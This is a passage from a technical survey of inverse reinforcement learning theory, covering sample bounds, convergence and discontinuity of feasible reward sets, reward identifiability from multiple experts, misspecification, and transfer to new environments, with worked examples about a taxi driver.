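draws keep the total error within 2ε, measured by the largest sum of absolute errors in any row. As in the bounds for Kamoutsi and colleagues' method, more data reduce the sampling error but not the error from the functions left out.

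From there, Dexter and colleagues follow Komanduru and Honorio's method for finite problems. Let

F_a = (I + γZ₁ + γ²Z₁² + …)(Z₁ − Z_a),

where Z₁ belongs to the expert's action. A reward with coefficients α makes the expert strictly optimal exactly when α · F_a φ(s) is positive for every state s and every other action a. The learner picks the α with the smallest sum of absolute values for which this quantity, computed from the estimates, is at least 1 on a grid of states. In one dimension a grid is cheap, and 40 points are enough to put every state within 0.05 of a grid point.

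The method again needs a strict margin β, because rewards that depend only on the state can't compensate for small errors in the transitions. Between grid points, the margin can shrink by up to cρ, where c is the largest distance to the nearest grid point and ρ bounds the slope. The recovered reward is correct if the error in F_a is below (β − cρ)/2. Without the cρ term, this is Komanduru and Honorio's requirement that the error be at most half the margin.

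The sample size grows as k² log(k/δ)/(β − cρ)², but k need not be large if the transitions are smooth. The coefficients shrink so fast with trigonometric functions and a suitable bound on a sixth-order derivative of the density that the number of draws is of order log(1/(βδ))/β³. But the constants are large. The general formula gives 160 billion draws per action for a problem with three actions, γ = 0.3, k = 5, β − cρ = 0.02, δ = 0.05, and rows of Z that sum to at most 1 in absolute value.

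The theorem also requires the absolute values in each row of Z to sum to less than 1/(2γ). If one of the basis functions is constant, as in the Legendre polynomials that Dexter and colleagues suggest, its row is a 1 followed by zeros, because probabilities integrate to 1. The condition then fails whenever γ is 1/2 or more. With such a basis, the guarantee covers only agents that discount a reward two steps away to less than a quarter of its value.

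The method also worked in experiments outside this range. Dexter and colleagues generated random problems with three actions, γ = 0.7 and polynomial transition densities. In the problem they examined most closely, the largest row sum was 1.45, about twice the limit of 0.71, and the margin was about 0.038. The logarithm of the failure rate still fell in proportion to n/k², as the theory predicts. Other problems with smaller margins needed more samples. When they tested the estimation of Z alone, with k = 5, 15 and 25, the learner needed fewer draws than the bound. The condition on γ therefore seems to be a limitation of the proof rather than the method.

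### More than one dimension

The numbers of grid points and coefficients both grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Dexter and colleagues argue that no method is likely to avoid this in general. If each of d coordinates can take |S| values and the transitions are arbitrary, the problem can be as hard as any problem with |S|^d states.

Dexter and colleagues keep the work from growing exponentially with the total number of dimensions when a problem splits into T separate blocks of at most q dimensions each. For every action, each block's next state must depend only on that block's current state. The learner then solves each block separately and adds up the rewards, so the work grows linearly with T and exponentially only with q. Dexter and colleagues cite evidence that people break complex movements into simpler subtasks in a similar way, but are unsure how well the assumption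 fits other applications.

This assumption is demanding because each block needs a reward under which the expert's action is strictly the best. For example, the blocks might be a cab's position and its fuel level. If turning left uses as much fuel as turning right, no reward based on fuel alone can strictly favour either turn. The theorem then doesn't apply, even though a reward based on position alone might explain the driver's choices.

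## Whether more data leads to the true reward

More data reduces the sampling errors in all these settings, but the estimates do not necessarily approach the expert's reward. Whether they converge, and to what, depends on what the learner estimates.

### Four estimates and their limits

The table covers four possible targets. The last two assume a soft-optimal model with rewards of the form w · φ.

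| Estimate | When it converges | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible reward set | Rewards may vary with action and stage, and the data cover every state, action and stage | The true feasible set | Continuity theorem of Metelli and colleagues |
| One reward picked from the set | The set converges, and the selection rule has a single best choice that varies continuously | The feasible reward that the rule favours | Standard argument for strictly convex rules |
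| Weights w of the reward model | Every change in the weights changes behaviour | The best-fitting weights | Min-max bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
| Imitating policy | As for the weights, except that changes with no effect on behaviour do no harm | The closest policy to the expert's that the model allows | The same bound |

A good policy is the easiest thing to recover. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching showed that a policy can come close to the expert's performance even while the reward weights keep changing from round to round.

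In classical theory, when n is large, the weights estimated from n trajectories are approximately normally distributed around their limit, with covariance K⁻¹ΣK⁻¹/n, where K is the curvature matrix from the 1/n bounds and Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals. The variance is very large in directions where the curvature is nearly zero. If the curvature is exactly zero, the data contain no information about the weights in that direction. The limit equals the expert's weights only if the expert is soft-optimal for some combination of these features. Otherwise, the limit is the combination whose soft-optimal policy has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's.

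### Three restrictions that make the feasible set jump

The feasible set converges because small changes to the reward, made separately for each action and stage, can offset errors in the transitions. To make rewards simpler or more informative, analysts often give up this freedom. Metelli and colleagues give three examples in which the feasible set of these restricted rewards jumps, however small the error ε in the transitions.

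With state-only rewards, their example works like the two-action example. The expert's action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε/4, and the learner's estimate is 1/2 − ε/4. If the other action leads there half the time, the order is reversed and the estimated set is again at a distance of 1 from the true one. (The paper prints the inequality for the estimated set the wrong way round, but the distance is right.)

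Rewards that stay the same over time cause a similar problem. Suppose a driver in the city centre takes the main road at the first stage and a side street at the second and last. The last choice shows that the side street's immediate reward is at least as high as the main road's, so the driver must have taken the main road earlier because of where it leads. If the side street keeps the driver in the centre half the time and the main road does so with probability 1/2 + ε/4, the centre must be worth at least as much as the suburbs at the last stage. If the main road's probability is estimated as 1/2 − ε/4, the suburbs seem to be worth at least as much as the centre.

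This driver is optimal if the reward is 1 for the side street, 1 − ε/10 for the main road and 1/2 for the suburbs. Taking the main road first loses ε/10 and gains ε/8. Under the estimate, the suburbs must be worth at least as much as the side street, and closing the gap of 1/2 changes at least one reward by at least 1/4. Metelli and colleagues report the same distance, although the rewards in their paper (1 for the main road and 1 − ε/6 for the side street) would make the driver's last choice a mistake. If the suburbs have a reward of −1, the distance grows to 1.

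The last restriction is a required margin. The learner accepts only rewards under which every alternative is either exactly as good as the expert's action or worse by at least a set amount. Suppose the expert's action leads to the good state with probability 0.6 and the alternative with probability 0.5. The reward that separates them most gives 1 to the expert's action, −1 to the alternative, 1 to the good state and −1 to the bad one, for a separation of 2 + 0.2 = 2.2. If the learner requires a margin of 2.2 but estimates the expert's probability as 0.55, the largest possible separation is 2.1. Only rewards that make the actions equally good remain, and the nearest to the original reward is at a distance of 1. Any underestimate of the expert's probability, however slight, has the same effect.

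The published example uses different numbers: a true probability of 1/2 + ε, an estimate of 1/2 − ε, a margin of 2 + 2ε(H − 1) and a horizon H of at least 1 + 1/ε. The all-zero reward satisfies the paper's definition, and swapping the rewards of the good and bad states restores the full margin, so the estimated set is not empty, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

The jump occurs because the required margin is the largest attainable. If the required margin were 1, a small change to the reward would make up for the error. Komanduru and Honorio assume that the problem has a margin instead of imposing one on every reward. Their margin has the opposite effect because it keeps the problem away from the borderline where state-only rewards jump.

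### Fixed problems and guarantees for all problems

With state-only rewards, the estimated set converges for any fixed gap between the two probabilities, as in the two-action example. At 95% confidence, 300 samples per action are enough for a gap of 0.1, but a gap of 0.001 requires about 3 million.

No sample size works for every gap. For any n, there is a problem with a gap of 0.1/√n, where the learner gets the order wrong about 44% of the time. A guarantee that covers all problems therefore can't put the error rate below about 44%, however large n is.

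An exact tie is worse, because the estimated set fails to converge even on that single problem. If both probabilities are 0.5, every reward is feasible. But the estimates almost never tie when n is large, so the learner nearly always rejects half of the rewards, and the error stays at 1 however large n gets.

Estimates also converge on any fixed problem with rare expert actions or low curvature λ in the min-max bound, but the data required grow without limit as the action's probability or λ approaches zero. With uniform sampling, by contrast, one sample size is enough for every environment with the same horizon and numbers of states and actions, provided the learner knows the expert's policy and rewards may depend on action and stage.

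### Why a chosen reward can jump

A single reward picked from the feasible set may change abruptly even if the set stays the same. Suppose the expert's road leads to the airport with probability 0.4, to the station with probability 0.4, and otherwise nowhere useful. The alternative road never leads anywhere useful. The reward is x for reaching the airport and y for reaching the station, with x and y nonnegative and x + y at most 1. All these rewards make the expert optimal whatever probabilities the learner estimates, so the feasible set stays the same.

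Now suppose the learner follows a rule like Ng and Russell's and picks the reward that maximizes the advantage of the expert's road over the alternative. This advantage is p̂₁x + p̂₂y, so the rule assigns the entire reward to the destination with the higher estimated probability. The result is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the two are about equally likely even after a billion trips. If the true probabilities were 0.41 and 0.39, the rule would eventually choose the airport, but that wouldn't show whether the driver prefers airports to stations.

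Subtracting (x² + y²)/2 from the advantage before maximizing it removes the jump. The best choice is then x = p̂₁ and y = p̂₂, which change only as much as the estimates do. More generally, a rule that minimizes a strictly convex function has only one best choice in a convex set. If the set and the function both converge, so does the choice, but a different rule would converge to a different reward.

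### Shrinking the tolerance

Even without such a rule, a learner can guarantee that if its rewards converge, their limit is exactly feasible, provided it accepts them under tolerances that decrease to zero. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove this, and show that it also holds for the limit of any convergent subsequence.

This is plausible because the expert's shortfall under an accepted reward is at most a fixed multiple of the tolerance. Changing a reward by at most e everywhere changes the shortfall by at most 2e/(1 − γ). As the tolerance goes to zero and the accepted rewards converge, both bounds go to zero, so the shortfall under the limiting reward must be zero.

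The proof assumes that every reward is a weighted average of finitely many known features. The weights then lie in a bounded, finite-dimensional region, so any sequence of weights the learner chooses has a convergent subsequence. With infinitely many features, there might be no such subsequence.

The theorem assumes that the expert's policy and the environment are known. It still holds with estimates in their place if the errors in the estimated shortfalls go to zero. But a tolerance that shrinks faster than these errors may exclude the true reward, so the tolerance should shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

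A slowly shrinking tolerance also solves the problem with exact ties. For the two actions with state-only rewards, a tolerance of n^(−1/4) is 0.1 at n = 10,000 samples per action, while the typical sampling error in the largest shortfall is about 0.014. So the learner correctly accepts every reward when the probabilities tie. When they differ, the accepted set slowly shrinks towards the correct half. With a gap of 0.1, the error is about 0.5 after 10,000 samples and 0.05 after 100 million. The estimate is therefore consistent for every gap, including zero, but no single sample size works for all gaps.

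The all-zero reward passes at every tolerance, so it is always among the possible limits unless the learner excludes it.

### What perfect observation leaves open

Even perfect data about a soft-optimal expert do not determine the value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V is the only unknown if the learner knows the policy, the environment, the discount factor and the temperature β, since each choice of V then gives exactly one reward.

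In the town with ten junctions and four turns at each, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The probabilities at each junction sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The other ten are the values of the junctions, which the learner can choose freely. More recordings of the same driver in the same town make the estimates of the 30 policy numbers more precise but do not determine the ten values.

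A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can separate immediate rewards from the value of what follows. Suppose turning left or right leads to one of two destinations, where the trip ends. The learner wants to know the difference in immediate reward, r, and the difference in the reward at the destinations, v. With β = 1, a patient driver with γ = 0.9 turns left 88% of the time, and an impatient one with γ = 0.5 does so 77% of the time. The log-ratios of these probabilities are about 2.0 and 1.2, so

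r + 0.9v = 2.0 and r + 0.5v = 1.2.

The solution is v = 2 and r = 0.2. Left is slightly better now and much better later.

A different environment can serve the same purpose as a different discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant if their decision problems are "value-distinguishing", meaning that any change to the reward, other than adding a constant, would alter the behavior of at least one expert. In the town, this condition involves 40 equations with 20 unknowns, ten values for each expert, so it usually holds if different turns lead to sufficiently different places.

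Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, single out the case in which the experts differ only in their discount factor. A little algebra shows that identification then fails exactly when some quantity varies between states but no action can affect its expected next value. For example, two taxi drivers may differ in how much they hate rain, but if nothing they do affects the weather, their choices will never show the difference.

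Time can also provide the contrast. A driver near the end of a shift has little future to consider, so late choices mostly reflect immediate rewards, while earlier ones also reflect what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the reward for the final state, the reward can often be identified up to a constant from a single expert with a finite horizon. When each turn always leads to the same junction, it is enough that the driver can stay put at the starting junction, can reach every other junction in at most d turns, and makes at least d + 1 decisions. Requiring the reward to stay the same over time also made the feasible set jump for an exactly optimal expert.

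Even when perfect data would identify the reward, the learner may need a lot of data to estimate it accurately. Cao and colleagues point out that the amount depends on whether the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the solution. In the example with two drivers, 1,000 recorded choices from each driver give v a standard error of about 0.3. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the equations would still have a unique solution, but the standard error would be about 14.

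### Wrong models of the expert

These results assume that the learner has the correct model of how the expert turns rewards into choices. If that model is wrong, more data make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, characterise how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given threshold. They conclude that a very mild departure can cause a very large error. For example, suppose staying on the road is worth 20 more to a soft-optimal driver than driving on the verge, and β = 1. Under the model, the driver chooses the verge about twice in a billion decisions. If the driver's hand slips and the car goes onto the verge once in a thousand decisions, the behaviour hardly changes, but the inferred difference converges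 to 6.9 instead of 20 as data accumulates.

A large error in the reward need not cause bad behaviour, which is the best reply to their result. A car trained on the reward with 6.9 would still keep off the verge in the same town, and the min-max bound on imitation holds even for experts who do not fit the model. But the error matters when circumstances change. If roadworks made the verge a shortcut worth 10, the car would take it even though the driver would not.

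Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how it errs, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve this. A driver who turns left 88% of the time may be soft-optimal and value turning left 2 units more than turning right. The driver may instead value turning right 2 units more but systematically choose badly, or have no preference and turn left out of habit. All three explanations predict the same 88%, so they fit equally well after any number of trips.

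One possible answer is to study people's mistakes where the reward is already known. An experimenter can pay people fixed amounts for each outcome, see how their choices differ from the best ones, and use the resulting model of their mistakes elsewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, describes work that adds such detail to the model of behaviour by hand and work that tries to learn the model from data. Studying mistakes under known rewards improves the assumption about behaviour but does not remove it, because using the model elsewhere still requires assuming that people make the same mistakes when nobody is paying them.

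### Transfer to new environments

Economists have long wanted to know people's rewards to predict how they will behave after circumstances change. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy does, so a model fitted to past decisions may fail. The ambiguity that remains in the reward can make these predictions wrong. A potential-shaping term averaged over next states cancels out only under the transition probabilities used to compute the average. In a new environment, the same term can make bad actions look good.

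*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two experts in different environments may not be enough to recover the reward when the data are finite. Its example has two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, actions do not affect the next state. In the other, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there from 0.25 to 0.25 + b. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant for any b above zero.

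Suppose the learner gets the sign wrong and infers a reward of −1 in state 1. In the first environment, the true and reversed rewards both predict random choices. In the second, with b = 0.01, the expert takes the special action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts about 50.2%. Telling the two rewards apart with 95% confidence takes roughly 130,000 recorded choices in that state.

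In a third environment, state 1 is permanent and the agent can choose whether to leave state 0 for it. Starting from state 0, the best policy has a value of about 15.5, and the policy trained on the reversed reward has a value of about 5.9. Averaged over both starting states, the loss is 4.81. (The transition formula printed for this environment refers to state 1 where it should refer to state 0. As printed, the loss would be about 1.1.)

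Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition for identification with an angle. Each environment has a subspace of changes to the reward that its expert's behaviour can't reveal. All these subspaces contain the constants, so the smallest angle between any two of them is zero. The next smallest, θ, measures how different the remaining ambiguities are. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

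C ε̂ / sin²(θ/2),

where C depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ quadruples the loss. To compensate, the learner has to reduce ε̂ by a factor of four, which takes 16 times as many demonstrations under their sample-size bound.

For the town with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the multiplier on ε̂ is at least 6.5 × 10²¹, even with θ at 90 degrees. Replacing the usual entropy bonus with one based on Tsallis entropy, which makes bad actions less rare, lowers this to about 2 × 10¹³. The researchers note that these worst-case conditions may be far from necessary.

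Another experiment tested the idea in a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. Two experts faced winds from different directions, and each supplied between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to two new grids, one with a third wind direction and one with no wind but with the actions reassigned.

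With a single expert, the learner can expect its reward to transfer only to similar environments. In this case, the 2024 bound contains a term that depends on how much the new environment's ambiguities differ from the old one's, and more data does not reduce that term. For exactly optimal experts, Zhao, Wang and Bai likewise prove that their learned reward mapping transfers to a second environment if it is similar enough to the first.

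### Choosing where to watch the expert

If the differences between environments matter this much, the learner should choose its environments carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner picks environments from a finite list and requests demonstrations in each one it picks. This makes sense when changing the environment is easy but the expert's time is scarce, as when a laboratory varies the weight of the objects that a skilled operator moves with a robot.

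The method measures information by the curvature of the soft-optimal value, as in the 1/n bounds. It first cycles through the list of environments until the reward estimate is reliable. After that, it compares the information each environment would add in each direction with what the learner already has in that direction, and picks the environment with the largest ratio.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of order

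d* D/(nm),

up to logarithmic factors. D is the number of independent directions in which the listed environments can reveal the reward, and d* is the effective dimension, which is at least βD. The loss thus falls in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, and the length of the list affects only the initial phase. The bound requires that this phase take up at most half of the rounds and that m not be too large. For simple cycling, the analysis gives a bound with the length of the list in place of D.

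In an environment outside the list, there is an additional error that depends on directions none of the listed environments reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this error, but a better choice of environments for the list can.

The initial phase could be very long. For the town with 12 turns per shift, β = 1, one demonstration per round and a separate reward for each turn at each junction, meeting the condition for ending it takes more than 12 million demonstrations at 95% confidence. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues instead devoted a third of the demonstrations to this phase, and also tried leaving it out.

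They generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, requested 100 demonstrations and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. In one type of set, all the environments were about equally different from each other. The other type mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments. The table gives the largest loss, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
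|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling through the list | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Active choice helps most when the environments differ unevenly, because cycling through the list uses many demonstrations on near-duplicates. The bound does not explain this advantage, because it improves on cycling only when the list has more than D environments. The list here has ten, and D could be as high as 99 if each state and action has its own reward.

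In these tests, learning a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions when the learner saw the expert in only one environment. The transfer advantage often cited for learning a reward instead of a policy appeared only with several environments.

In another test with 100 random mazes, active choice without an initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. The experiments used simulated experts who followed the soft-optimal model, in problems small enough to solve exactly.

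Villin and colleagues report that when experts do not follow the model, all the transfer guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. A wrong temperature, which they mention as an example, can be harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, as long as the learner allows large enough rewards. But if a driver avoids motorways out of habit in every environment, the learner will infer a dislike of motorways, and choosing the environments more cleverly will not correct that error.
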